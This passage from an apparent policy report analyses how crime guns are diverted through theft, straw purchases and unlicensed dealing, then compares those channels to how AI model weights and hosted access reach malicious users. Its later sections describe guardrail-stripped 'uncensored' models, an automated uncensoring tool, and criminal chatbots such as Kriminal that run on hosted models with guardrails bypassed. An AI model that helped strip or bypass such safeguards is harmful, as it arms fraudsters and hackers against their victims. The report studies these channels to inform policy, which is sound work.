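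*Underground Gun Markets in Chicago* (Ludwig 2019), the final report on the project behind this work, calls 2.8% a lower bound and says the true figure could be much higher. The Chicago records leave out guns that owners never reported stolen and guns stolen outside the city, including in suburbs a few miles away. The researchers obtained national data to account for thefts outside Chicago, but the data proved unusable. California's records cover the whole state, which probably explains part of the difference between 2.8% and 8%, but they still miss guns stolen in Arizona or Nevada and carried into California.

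### Why the two figures cannot be multiplied

The 15% and the 8% from California both refer to guns that owners reported stolen and police later recovered. The 15% is a share of stolen guns and the 8% is a share of crime guns, so multiplying them to get 1.2% does not give a meaningful share.

The two percentages can be compared by converting them to numbers of guns. Fifteen per cent of the 126,941 stolen guns is about 19,000, which is 5% of the 381,213 crime guns, while 8% of the crime guns is about 30,500. Most of the extra 11,500 were presumably stolen before 2010. If police recovered such a gun in 2012, it counts towards the 8% but not the 15%, which covers only thefts reported in 2010 or later.

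The two shares can also move in opposite directions. In California, the chance that police would recover a stolen gun within a year rose from 5% in 2010 to 8% in 2021. But among guns recovered in violent crimes, the share with a theft report fell from 6% or 7% to just under 4%. By then, owners were reporting fewer thefts, and privately made firearms had grown to about a fifth of all recoveries.

The theft rate can be multiplied by the recovery rate because the recovery rate is a share of the guns counted in the theft rate. Nationally, private owners report about 0.05% of the gun stock as stolen each year, and police recover about 30% of those guns, or roughly 0.016% of the stock a year. That is about 12% of the stock rate of 0.13%, or 15% using average recoveries for 2017 to 2023 instead of the high total for 2023. This estimate is rough because it leaves out guns stolen before 2019 and assumes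 that police treated every recovered stolen gun as a crime gun and submitted it for tracing.

| | Stolen guns that police recovered | Crime guns with a theft report |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2010–2021 | 15% | 8% |
| Chicago | about 20% | 2.8% |
| United States, 2019–2023 | 30% | 12% to 15% (rough estimate) |

The national share may be higher than California's because theft is more common elsewhere. Private owners in California reported about 20 stolen guns a year per 100,000 people, compared with about 60 nationally and 180 in Mississippi.

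### The dispute over theft

In *Gun Markets*, Cook (2018) regards the role of theft as unsettled but thinks most of the evidence points to a minor one. His evidence includes the Chicago match and the finding that only about 4% of recently admitted state prisoners who had a gun during their crime said they had stolen it. An older survey had put theft at 32%, but its sample of prisoners was not representative. His Chicago study also compares about 250,000 gun thefts a year with 32 million purchases, gifts and other transfers, a ratio of roughly 1%.

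The 1% figure is the weakest of these arguments. Nearly all of the 32 million transactions supply guns to people who will never use them in a crime, so theft's share of all transactions is weak evidence of its share of the few that arm criminals. Police recover about half a million crime guns a year, which is under 2% of 32 million, so a source that accounts for 1% of all transactions could in principle supply half of the crime guns.

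Cook cites Kleck and Wang's *The Myth of Big-Time Gun Trafficking* for the opposing view that theft is central to how criminals get guns. One argument for this view is that a quarter of a million stolen guns a year would be enough to arm everyone who commits the roughly half a million gun robberies, assaults and murders. Cook accepts the arithmetic, but it shows only that theft could supply these criminals, and the low recovery rates suggest that many stolen guns go elsewhere.

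A stronger argument is that stolen guns turn up in crime far more often than others. The best evidence is the California hazard ratio of about nine for handguns reported stolen, from Robinson and colleagues. Some of that difference may come from how police define a crime gun. Knowingly having a stolen gun is a crime, so a pistol found in a glovebox may count as a crime gun only because it was reported stolen. The ratio also measures the risk for each stolen gun, so if few guns are stolen, they can still be a small share of all crime guns.

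Police records also provide direct evidence that stolen guns are used in violent crimes. The Trace and NBC collected more than 800,000 records of stolen and recovered guns from over 1,000 police agencies, and matched serial numbers to identify more than 23,000 stolen guns that police recovered between 2010 and 2016. These guns were linked to more than 1,500 violent acts, including murders and armed robberies. The investigation doesn't show what share of crime guns were stolen, because it covered only agencies that provided usable records.

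### Immediate and original sources

Much of the disagreement comes from asking about different points in a gun's history. The immediate source of a crime gun is whoever last supplied it, while the original source is how it first left lawful possession. If a burglar steals a pistol and sells it to a drug dealer, who sells it to a robber, the immediate source is the drug dealer and the original source is theft.

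Prison surveys record only the immediate source of a gun. The robber in this example would truthfully say that he bought the pistol, and he may not know it was stolen. The 4% who said they had stolen their guns, and the 7% in Ludwig's survey of Illinois prisoners, are therefore not upper limits on the share of crime guns that were stolen at some point.

Matching recovered guns to theft reports gives better evidence of their original source. A match shows that someone reported the gun stolen before police recovered it, however many people had it in between. The person who reported it was probably a lawful owner, since a drug dealer is unlikely to tell the police about a stolen pistol. Missing thefts between criminals does not weaken the measure, because those guns had already been diverted.

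One gun can also be diverted more than once. The Trace describes a pistol stolen from a former state trooper's unlocked truck in South Carolina in 2008. Police recovered it in a drug arrest and returned it to him, and in 2011 someone stole it from his truck again. Four years later, a man with a felony conviction used it to kill a police officer in New York. The records don't show how the gun got from South Carolina to him.

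There is little evidence about what happens to guns between their theft and their use in crime. Police and researchers told The Trace that thieves usually sell guns or trade them for drugs, and a burglar in Colorado described selling four for about $1,400 by telling people he had them. Billings (2023) found in *Smoking gun?* that after people got a new permit to carry a concealed handgun, they became nearly four times as likely to have a gun stolen, and violent gun crime in their neighbourhood rose by 8%. Billings interprets this as evidence that stolen guns reach violent criminals. But he also found that people seek permits after becoming victims of crime, so rising crime could account for some of the link.

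The matching data allow a rough estimate of how many crime guns were originally stolen. If owners report 68% to 75% of thefts, and police recover unreported stolen guns as often as reported ones, California's estimate rises from 8% to 11% or 12%, and the national estimate rises from between 12% and 15% to between 16% and 22%. Theft is therefore probably the original source of between one in ten and one in five crime guns, several times the share that prisoners admit to stealing themselves.

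## Straw purchase and illegal resale

Owners willingly sold, gave or lent most of the crime guns that were not stolen. Researchers find these transfers harder to count than thefts because neither side has much reason to report them.

### What makes a purchase a straw purchase

A straw purchase is a crime because the purchaser falsely claims to be the actual buyer. Every purchaser must state on a federal form whether he is the actual buyer, and ATF warns on the form that a false "yes" is a felony. Who counts as the actual buyer depends mostly on what the people involved agreed before the sale and whose money paid for the gun.

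A man who uses his own money to buy his wife a pistol as a gift is the actual buyer, because ATF Form 4473 treats a genuine gift as the giver's purchase. The instructions in an older edition, quoted in Orchid Advisors' *Three Most Common ATF Form 4473 Mistakes*, also describe a Mr Smith who gives Mr Jones the money to buy a gun for him, in which case Mr Jones is not the actual buyer. In both cases, the dealer sees a man with a clean record paying for a gun. Even a genuine gift is illegal if the giver knows that the recipient is a prohibited person.

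Buying a gun for a relative who could have bought it himself is also a straw purchase. Bruce Abramski bought a Glock pistol for his uncle, who could lawfully own one. According to MPR News' *Supreme Court rules on 'straw purchaser' law* (2014), the uncle had written him a $400 cheque three days earlier with "Glock 19 handgun" on the memo line. Police later arrested Abramski on suspicion of a bank robbery. Prosecutors never charged him with the robbery, but they charged him with lying on the purchase form.

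Abramski argued that his answer made no difference, since his uncle would have passed the check. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4. Abramski and the dissenting justices thought Congress had deliberately limited the law to the person at the counter as part of a political compromise. They pointed out that it had left later resales and gifts largely unregulated. The majority replied that a purchase arranged in advance for someone else is part of the dealer's sale, and that the person who arranged and paid for it is the buyer.

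Abramski's purchase was illegal, but it was not a diversion, because the pistol went to someone who could lawfully own it. A count of straw purchases will therefore include some that were not diversions.

A buyer who resells his gun a month later is harder to classify. If he bought it for himself and then needed the money, he made an ordinary private sale. If he had already agreed to get it for a particular person, he made a straw purchase. If he paid with his own money, hoping to find a customer, he was the actual buyer, though doing this regularly is unlicensed dealing. In Shooting Sports USA's *Deciphering The Language Of The Revised ATF Form 4473*, the attorney Ryan Cleckner explains that buyers who planned to resell were often confused about what to answer on the form. ATF has since added questions, partly to find out whether the buyer intends to pass the gun to a prohibited person.

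In all three cases, the dealer's records show one sale to one person who passed a background check. To prove a straw purchase, investigators need evidence of the earlier agreement, such as the uncle's cheque.

### Unlicensed sellers and corrupt dealers

An unlicensed dealer buys guns mainly to resell them. Unlike a straw purchaser, he doesn't need a customer in mind when he buys, and he might never lie to a licensed dealer, because he can buy all his guns second-hand from private owners. Federal law sets no number of sales at which a private seller becomes a dealer. Someone without a license may break the law by buying six guns to resell at a profit, even though he may be allowed to sell six guns from his late father's collection.

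A private sale without a background check can arm a criminal without the seller breaking the law, and such sales make straw purchasers less necessary. A man with a felony conviction doesn't need his girlfriend to buy him a pistol if he can find a private seller who asks no questions.

Corrupt dealers hold a licence and knowingly supply criminals, for example by selling to an obvious straw purchaser or leaving a sale out of the records. A dealer deceived by a straw purchaser is not corrupt. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a dealer who suspects a customer and says nothing leaves the same paperwork as one who suspects nothing.

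A trace shows little about how a gun was diverted, because the first retail buyer it identifies may be a straw purchaser, an unlicensed dealer or an honest owner who sold the gun to a neighbour.

### ATF's trafficking investigations

The largest body of evidence on these channels comes from ATF's casework. ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis* surveyed agents about 9,708 investigations they had opened between 2017 and 2021 and closed by March 2023. The agents identified at least one trafficking channel in 8,373 of them.

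| Channel | Share of cases | Average guns per case | Total guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing | 40.7% | 20 | 68,388 |
| Straw purchase | 39.5% | 11 | 37,749 |
| Theft from licensed dealers | 17.3% | 14 | 20,202 |
| Theft from private owners | 7.9% | 14 | 9,319 |
| Gun shows, flea markets and auctions | 3.0% | 59 | 14,775 |
| Corrupt licensed dealers | 1.6% | 57 | 7,795 |

The shares overlap because one case can involve several channels, such as when an unlicensed dealer uses straw purchasers to buy the guns he sells. Unlicensed dealing and straw purchase appear in almost the same number of cases, but unlicensed dealing accounts for nearly twice as many guns. The averages are probably somewhat low, because ATF seems to have counted some cases with an unknown number of guns as zero.

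Most ATF investigations were small. Of the 7,779 with a gun count, 57% involved five guns or fewer, and together those cases accounted for only 4% of the guns. Another 55 cases (0.7%) accounted for 134,424 of the 229,686 guns, almost 59%. The median among those 55 was 485 guns and the mean was 2,444, so a few must have been far bigger than the others.

What ATF counts as a firearm may partly explain this concentration. Police recovered 96,811 trafficked "firearms" in these investigations, but 76,955 lacked enough information for a trace. ATF attributes this partly to large seizures of silencers, unserialised guns and conversion devices, which make a gun fire automatically. If a few of the biggest cases consisted mainly of such parts, complete guns would be less concentrated than the 59% suggests. The totals also include agents' estimates of guns that police never recovered.

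ATF agents linked trafficked guns to a shooting in 24% of the straw purchase cases where they could tell whether there was a link, compared with 16% for unlicensed dealing. But ATF may have found some of those straw purchasers because of a shooting. The share of its cases that started with a referral from a local centre that analyses evidence from crime guns rose from about 13% in 2017 to 33% in 2021.

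Straw purchasers also differed from other traffickers by sex. Women made up 16% of traffickers whose sex ATF recorded, but 72% of those women were involved as straw purchasers. Nationally, the share of traced crime guns first bought by women rose from 17% in 2017 to 22% in 2023. The rise could reflect more straw purchasing, or more women buying guns for themselves and then losing or reselling them.

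Corrupt dealers appeared in almost 9% of the investigations in ATF's previous report, published in 2000, and in less than 2% of those in the newer one. ATF suggests that better screening, regulation and deterrence may explain the fall. However, the number of cases involving corrupt dealers hardly changed, from 133 to 136, while the total number of investigations rose from 1,530 to more than 8,000. The share may have fallen more because of which cases ATF chose to investigate than because of a change among dealers.

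### Where prisoners got their guns

Prisoners can describe transfers that ATF never investigated. Alper and Glaze (2019), in *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes*, analysed 2016 interviews with 24,848 people in 364 state and federal prisons. About 21% had a gun with them during the offence that put them in prison. Interviewers asked this group how they got the gun and, where relevant, from whom or what kind of place.

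- 43% got it on the street or from the underground market.
- 25% got it from a family member or friend, or as a gift.
- 7% found it at the scene of the crime.
- 7% bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name.
- 6% stole it.

Most of the others either said someone else had brought the gun or gave an answer that fitted no category. Prisoners could give more than one answer. These figures leave out more than a tenth of those who had carried a gun, mostly because they gave no usable answer about where it came from.

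The largest category, the underground market at 43%, is also the vaguest. Alper and Glaze define it to include drug dealers, other criminals and middlemen for stolen goods. A stolen pistol and a straw-purchased one would both count if the prisoner bought them from a drug dealer, so the 43% measures where prisoners got their guns but not how the guns reached that market.

Straw purchases are also hard to identify among the guns from family and friends. The survey has a single category for gifts and guns that someone bought for the prisoner, which covers 11% of those who had a gun. These will include straw purchases, presents from years before, and guns that a friend bought on the street.

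Dividing the survey's retail figures by its figures for gun possession suggests that about 14% of prisoners who had a gun during a homicide got it from a retail source, compared with about 4% of those who had one during a robbery. Retail sources here include pawn shops, flea markets and gun shows. Perhaps the share is higher for homicide because more of those prisoners had no earlier conviction that would have stopped the sale.

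### The Chicago Inmate Survey

The Chicago survey behind the 7% theft figure cited earlier gives more detail on how individual guns changed hands. In 2016, researchers interviewed 221 recently sentenced men from Chicago, all with some record of gun crime. Cook, Pollack and White (2018) report in *Results of the Chicago Inmate Survey of Gun Access and Use* that 94% either could not have qualified for the licence Illinois requires of gun owners or did not have one when arrested. Only 53% of the men invited took part. The researchers checked some answers against police records and found them generally accurate, although 13% of the men denied ever owning a gun despite a past gun arrest.

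The men described 332 guns they had owned in the six months before their arrest. They had bought 46% of them, received 10% as gifts and shared 8% with other people. Friends were the most common source, supplying 30% of the guns, followed by acquaintances at 16% and strangers at 12%. Only three guns came directly from a shop.

In about 5% of cases, someone else had bought the gun for the surveyed prisoner. Cook and colleagues treat these as straw purchases and suggest they are rare because police can trace a recovered gun to its first buyer, which makes straw purchasing risky. But the 5% covers only guns that the prisoner got directly from the person who bought them for him. If a straw purchaser sold a pistol to the prisoner's friend, who then sold it to the prisoner, the survey would record a purchase from a friend.

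Many of the men said guns were everywhere in their neighbourhoods, but getting one wasn't always quick. Of the 65 who were looking for a gun when they found the one they were arrested with, about 40% had searched for more than a week and 15% for more than a month. Those who paid cash typically paid about $200.

Only 28 men in the survey said they had sold or traded a gun in the previous six months. More than half of them reported just one gun, and nobody reported more than 12, so no one described trafficking on the scale of ATF's biggest cases. The survey may have failed to reach such traffickers, they may have kept quiet, or the last step in Chicago's gun market may consist mostly of people passing single guns to people they know.

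### Two months and three years

The median time between the men getting a gun and being arrested with it was 61 days, and almost a quarter had owned theirs for less than a week. The mean was 448 days because a few had kept the same gun for years. For men who got a gun to protect themselves at an upcoming event, the typical time was 21 days. These figures measure time to arrest, so the time to the crime may have been shorter. According to *The Last Link* (2019), which uses the same interviews, 42% of the men who used a gun in their crime had not owned any gun six months before their arrest.

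Time-to-crime is much longer because it is measured from the last known retail sale. ATF reports a national median of 2.9 years for 2023, about 17 times the Chicago survey's two months. For Chicago, Cook and colleagues cite a median of 10.4 years from first sale to recovery, so the typical crime gun there had spent about ten years with other people before reaching the man caught with it.

In California's records, lawful resales explain little of that time. When Laqueur and colleagues measured from a gun's last legal transfer instead of its first, the median fell only from 14.9 years to 12.8. The records can't show whether a gun stayed with its last lawful owner after that transfer or passed through several illegal sales.

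ATF considers a time-to-crime under three years suspiciously short, but the measure also changes with gun sales. The national median fell from 4.2 years in 2017 to 2.1 years in 2021, after Americans bought record numbers of guns, and rose again as sales dropped. When more of the guns in circulation are new, more crime guns will be new too, even if traffickers do nothing differently.

ATF compared the ages of crime guns with the ages of guns that dealers had sold. Guns sold in 2022 made up 6.7% of sales over the previous 20 years but 22% of the traced guns that police recovered in 2023. ATF reasons that thieves don't know how old a gun is before they steal it, so stolen guns should be a roughly random sample of the guns people own. Crime guns are much newer than such a sample would be, so ATF concludes that many of them must come from other forms of diversion, such as straw purchases.

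The comparison is useful, but it has two weaknesses. Thieves may not take a random sample of guns, because many steal from cars, where the guns could well be newer than those stored away at home. ATF also compared crime guns with sales of all types of gun, although pistols make up about three-quarters of crime guns and reach police much sooner after sale than other types. The median time-to-crime in 2022 and 2023 was 2.3 years for pistols, 7 years for shotguns and 8.8 years for revolvers.

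Better evidence comes from *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns*, a study of California sales between 2010 and 2021. Among guns that police recovered within a year of sale, owners had reported 6.9% lost or stolen. This is far above the 0.8% for all sales, so theft does put new guns at risk, but more than nine in ten of the recovered guns had no such report. Counting unreported thefts would raise the 6.9% somewhat, while excluding false reports would lower it, since a straw purchaser may report a gun stolen to explain why police might find it on someone else. Most new crime guns in California therefore seem to have stayed with their buyer or passed to someone else by agreement.

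### Whether a few dealers supply most crime guns

ATF found in 1998 that 1.2% of licensed dealers had sold more than 57% of traced crime guns. Many licence holders sell very few guns, so the busiest shops would sell most of the crime guns even if every dealer were equally careful. The figure therefore doesn't prove that a small number of bad shops arm criminals, although people often cite it as proof.

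Suppose one shop sells 10,000 guns and police later recover 100 of them in crimes, while another sells 100 and police recover one. The first shop has supplied 100 times as many crime guns, but a gun from either shop has the same 1% chance of being recovered in a crime.

Laqueur and colleagues calculated how concentrated crime guns were among California dealers, with and without adjusting for sales. Without the adjustment, 10% of dealers accounted for 95% of crime guns. With it, about 12.5% of dealers accounted for close to 25%, roughly twice what an even spread would give. Some dealers seem to sell a disproportionate number of guns that end up in crime, but the difference is much smaller than it appears in the raw figures.

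Chance probably explains part of the remaining differences between shops. If every gun had a 1% chance of recovery, a shop that sold 35 guns would have about a 70% chance of selling no crime guns. Another small shop might sell two crime guns and appear to be among the worst in the state. But chance does not explain all of the differences. Shops with high rates of failed background checks tended to sell more crime guns and have a shorter time-to-crime. Dealers who also worked as pawnbrokers sold more crime guns than those who did not.

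California's crime guns have also become less concentrated among dealers. At the start of the 2010s, a quarter of dealers accounted for half of the crime guns that police recovered within a year of sale. By 2019, a quarter accounted for only about 35%. Laqueur and colleagues think this may reflect the state's efforts to close problem shops. Another possibility is that police were recovering many more recently sold guns by 2019, so fewer dealers had no guns recovered just by chance.

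A dealer can have high numbers without being corrupt. Straw purchasers may choose a shop because it has low prices, is close to home or has staff who are less likely to ask questions, and only the last is the dealer's fault. The concentration of sales among dealers is also separate from the concentration in ATF's 55 largest cases. For example, a trafficker who buys 300 guns from 60 shops would create one very large case but barely change any shop's record.

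### Why the rankings disagree

The split between immediate and original sources affects the ranking of every channel, not just theft.

| Source | What it observes | Leading channel | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATF investigations | Trafficking cases that ATF took on | Unlicensed dealing, 40.7% | 17.3% from dealers, 7.9% from private owners |
| National prison survey | How the prisoner got the gun | Street or underground market, 43% | 6% |
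| Chicago Inmate Survey | How the prisoner got the gun | Cash purchase, 46% | 7% |
| California police records | Earlier theft reports on recovered guns | Not recorded | 8% |

Suppose a woman buys a pistol for her boyfriend, who has a felony conviction. A year later he sells it to a friend, who lends it to a cousin. Two weeks after that, police arrest the cousin with it. If ATF investigates, it will record a straw purchase. A trace will lead to the woman and give a time-to-crime of just over a year. The cousin will tell a prison interviewer that he borrowed the gun from a relative two weeks before his arrest. Police will find no theft report. These accounts are all accurate, but they would put the same pistol in different channels.

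ATF's figures also depend on which crimes it investigates. It investigates thefts from dealers but generally not thefts from private homes and cars, so 68% of its cases involving stolen guns include guns stolen from dealers and only 31% include guns stolen from private owners. Yet about 95% of the guns reported stolen are taken from private owners. The 7.9% figure for private theft is therefore a poor guide to where criminals get guns, though it fairly describes ATF's workload.

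Prisoners' answers cover guns that no agency investigated, but they describe only the last transfer. For stolen guns, theft reports can supply some of the earlier history. Nobody reports a successful straw purchase, so there is no comparable record to match against crime guns.

We can still roughly estimate how many crime guns change hands by agreement. Among guns traced in 2022 and 2023 for which police identified a possessor, that person was also the recorded buyer in about 19% of cases. If theft was the original source of another 10% to 20%, about 60% to 70% left their first buyer through a sale, gift, loan or straw purchase. That range is rough because police identified no possessor for nearly a third of traced guns. It also includes lawful private sales to people who later committed crimes, which none of these sources can separate from straw purchases and unlicensed dealing.

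## How released weights reach malicious users

Most crime guns change hands before the crime, but a malicious user can download public model weights directly, just as a student would, because the websites that host them are open to almost everyone.

Theft and deception become useful to malicious users again when a developer gives the weights only to approved recipients, or keeps them and sells hosted access. The table pairs each channel of gun diversion with its nearest equivalent for each kind of release. No published study makes these pairings, and some are less exact than others.

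| Gun channel | Public weights | Gated release | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying from a dealer in one's own name | Direct download | Successful application | Ordinary account |
| Theft | Not needed | Copying the file from the developer or an approved holder | Stolen keys and passwords |
| Straw purchase | Not needed | Applying on behalf of someone else | Opening an account for someone else or with false details |
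| Private resale and unlicensed dealing | Reposting the file, which many licences allow | Passing the file on | Reselling access |
| Corrupt dealer | No real equivalent, since there is no check to evade | Staff who knowingly approve a false application | A provider that knowingly serves criminals |

### Direct download and licences

Only 7% of American prisoners who had a gun during their offence had bought it from a licensed dealer under their own name, partly because many would have failed the background check. Downloading public weights requires no such check, so nearly all malicious users may get them directly that way. Some will prefer a copy that someone else has altered or compressed, but they can usually download that openly too.

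Some licences, such as Llama's, forbid certain uses, while Mistral released its 7B model under a standard software licence that doesn't restrict how it is used. Users accept any restrictions by ticking a box or just by using the file. Breaking a model licence usually exposes the user only to a civil claim, and the developer has to discover the breach first.

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that people often ignore the licence terms of open models. They identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. At least 25.5% of the open models behind these applications (apparently 25 of 98) were used in breach of their licences. These breaches were not necessarily crimes, since they could include charging money for a model licensed only for non-commercial use.

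### Uncensored versions

A malicious user who wants a model without guardrails rarely has to remove them, because other people have already done so and posted the results. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study from the company 10a Labs, tried to count these versions on Hugging Face. They searched for telltale keywords and went through everything that 15 prolific producers had published, which gave 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages on which users post a model or dataset. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the candidates, and it linked 12,360 of them to guardrail removal:

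- 3,471 were original uncensored models.
- 8,164 were compressed copies of such models.
- 547 were merges of several models.
- 178 were datasets.

A compressed copy stores the weights less precisely, so the file is smaller and the model runs on an ordinary computer. Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, more than nine for each, while the remaining originals averaged just under two.

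Most of the 12,360 repositories repackage someone else's work, so they hold fewer than 12,360 different models. Garcia and colleagues did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. On the other hand, they left out other hosting sites and anything that people share privately.

The people who make uncensored models are mostly different from those who repackage them. At least 1,055 accounts have published an original, and 61% of these have published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of the compressed copies. Overall volume explains part of this concentration, as it does for gun dealers. One of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, only 364 of them uncensored.

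New uncensored models have been appearing much faster since November 2025, when a tool that automates uncensoring came into use. Garcia and colleagues counted about 89 originals a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports a similar rise, from about 600 models under one common label in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026. The supply doesn't depend on any one country's developers. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, before settling at a little under half.

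Lin and colleagues had earlier counted 11,598 uncensored models using a different method. They started from about 1,200 known uncensored models and used the links between models and training data to infer which others were uncensored. All 84 models in a random sample they tested were uncensored, which suggests an error rate below about 4%. But their definition is broader because it includes models that never had guardrails, not just those that someone deliberately stripped of them. One such model is Mistral's original 7B model, the most downloaded on their list with more than 19 million downloads, which plenty of ordinary developers used as a starting point for their own work.

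### Applications built on uncensored models

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. Chatbots made up 37%, while security tools and document processing made up 16% each. GPT-5 classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that requires a model without guardrails. The other 75% could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

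The 25% is a share of published code projects, many of which may have no users. It does not measure the share of uncensored models, or of their users, involved in crime. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) between them, or roughly seven each. Only nine of the projects were dedicated malware generators.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most of the growth came before the surge in uncensored models, so a shortage of these models had probably not been holding developers back. Garcia and colleagues think the growth is better explained by the spread of Ollama, a program that downloads and starts a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama. This explanation is plausible, but the study has no comparison with ordinary AI applications, which may have multiplied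 just as quickly.

Some of the supply comes from businesses that operate openly. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and released it. Other people then posted 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub projects use either that model or the company's service. At least one of the projects is a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. This is probably the closest match to the ordinary gun trade, in which a business sells a lawful product and a few buyers use it to commit crimes.

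### What is known about criminal use

The number of uncensored models shows what malicious users could get, but there is much less evidence of what they actually use.

Lin and colleagues checked 188 AI applications listed in online directories and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 on GitHub, and 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Forum members mostly wanted the models for erotic role-play, malicious code and help with hacking. Experienced members also gave newcomers scripts and instructions for building their own alternatives to paid criminal chatbots.

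The study is the most direct evidence available because it deals specifically with open weights. But it covers adverts, tutorials and working applications rather than attacks or victims. Its definition of cybercrime is also broad, with erotic role-play and storytelling making up two of its four categories. Some of that material involves children and is plainly criminal, but much of the rest may be legal.

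Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed the spread of hacking frameworks, programs that let an AI model carry out the steps of an attack by itself, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model. The NCSC does not say how many attacks used open models and how many used stolen or resold access to hosted ones. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that ordinary security measures would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

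The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the framework getting the most attention at the time. Martin doesn't report which models they used with it. The same framework could probably run on either a downloaded model or one accessed through a stolen account, so the warning is little help in identifying where the models came from.

A September report from Google's threat researchers is similarly ambiguous. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that ran AI models inside cloud systems it had broken into. This gave the group free computing power and made outside monitoring harder. Public weights would suit this purpose well, since anyone who has them can install them on a victim's machines. But a victim's cloud account may also include access to hosted models, and Ticong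 doesn't name the models the group used.

Security companies can sometimes identify a criminal chatbot's underlying model by analyzing the chatbot. TechRadar's *Watch out AI fans* reports that researchers at Cato CTRL found two services sold as versions of WormGPT. One ran on Grok, a hosted model from xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. Two cases are too few to show whether criminal chatbots more often use hosted or open-weight models. The number of adverts is also a poor guide because, according to the security company Rapid7, many of these services are short-lived or deceptive.

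### The LLaMA leak

The closest AI case to gun diversion is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. Meta announced the model that February and offered the weights to researchers, who had to apply and accept a licence for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download LLaMA without applying, although Meta asked websites to remove copies.

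The leak was a diversion in the sense used for guns, because someone broke a rule about who could hold the weights. It is unclear whether that person was an approved researcher, an applicant who meant to leak the files or an outsider who stole them, so the leak can't be matched to a single channel of gun diversion.

The leak also differed from gun diversion in that a single transfer ended the restriction for everyone. A straw purchaser who buys one pistol arms one person, and the dealer can still refuse the next customer. The leak made a difference for only a short time, because in July 2023 Meta let the public download a better model, Llama 2, leaving malicious users little reason to look for the leaked one.

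One leak is not enough to estimate how often gated models leak. That would require a list of every model that developers have given only to approved recipients, including those that never leaked, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

### Stolen, borrowed and resold access

Companies charge for hosted access to models and can refuse customers, so people have a reason to steal access, lie to get it or buy it from someone else.

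Thieves usually take a key, a string of characters that the provider uses to identify a customer's software and bill the customer. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's security business Mandiant dealt with several such thefts in 2026, at companies in finance, retail, technology and transport. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers used a key stolen from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for three weeks and consumed $600,000 of credit.

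Other thieves look for AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. Techzine reports that the security company Pillar set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions on them between December 2025 and January 2026, about 970 a day. Because the servers were decoys, the sessions show how actively people are searching but not how much they steal.

Unlike a stolen pistol, a stolen key is still in its owner's hands after the theft, so he may notice only when the bill arrives. Once he notices, he can cancel the key for everyone who has a copy, whereas a gun owner can't disable a stolen pistol.

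Often someone other than the thief uses the stolen access. Mandiant has begun to see some criminals specialise in breaking in while others run what it calls "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen access and resell it. This is much like a burglar selling guns to a middleman. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes one service, Jet Night, that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. The security company Sophos has seen sellers on underground markets offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok through shared accounts and brokers.

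Some buyers of stolen access may just want a discount. David warns ordinary customers to be suspicious of premium AI priced far below the provider's own rate, which suggests that such customers are part of the market. A large trade in stolen access therefore doesn't prove that there are equally many malicious users. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) provides a firmer link to harm. It reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool for sale on criminal forums.

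Straw purchases also have an equivalent with hosted models. The provider can check the person who opens an account, but not the people that person shares the model's answers with. *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026) describes resellers who use fraud to offer access to leading models at a tenth of the normal price.

The best-documented reseller is Kriminal, a chatbot for criminals that anyone can find through Google. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd, August 2026) reports that paid plans run from $12.99 to $99 a month. Kriminal's sellers deny that it is someone else's model with the guardrails bypassed, but researchers at the security company ThreatDown examined the website's code and found that it mostly is. The code lists Grok as the main model and links to the pages where Kriminal's operators buy credit from suppliers, so they appear to pay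 for access rather than steal it.

The chatbot identified itself to the researchers as Grok 4, but the code lists versions of Grok 3, so the two sources agree on the company but not on the model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* treats the chatbot's answers as only suggestive, since its operators could make it say anything. The evidence for a second supplier, Anthropic, is weaker, because the code names Claude but doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it.

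xAI's terms forbid both bypassing the guardrails and reselling the model's output, according to SiliconANGLE. They are at least easier to enforce than a licence on public weights, because xAI can close an account once it knows which one to close. Finding it may be difficult, though. ThreatDown points out that Kriminal depends on about a dozen legitimate companies for hosting, payments, search and models, and that each sees only its own part of the operation.

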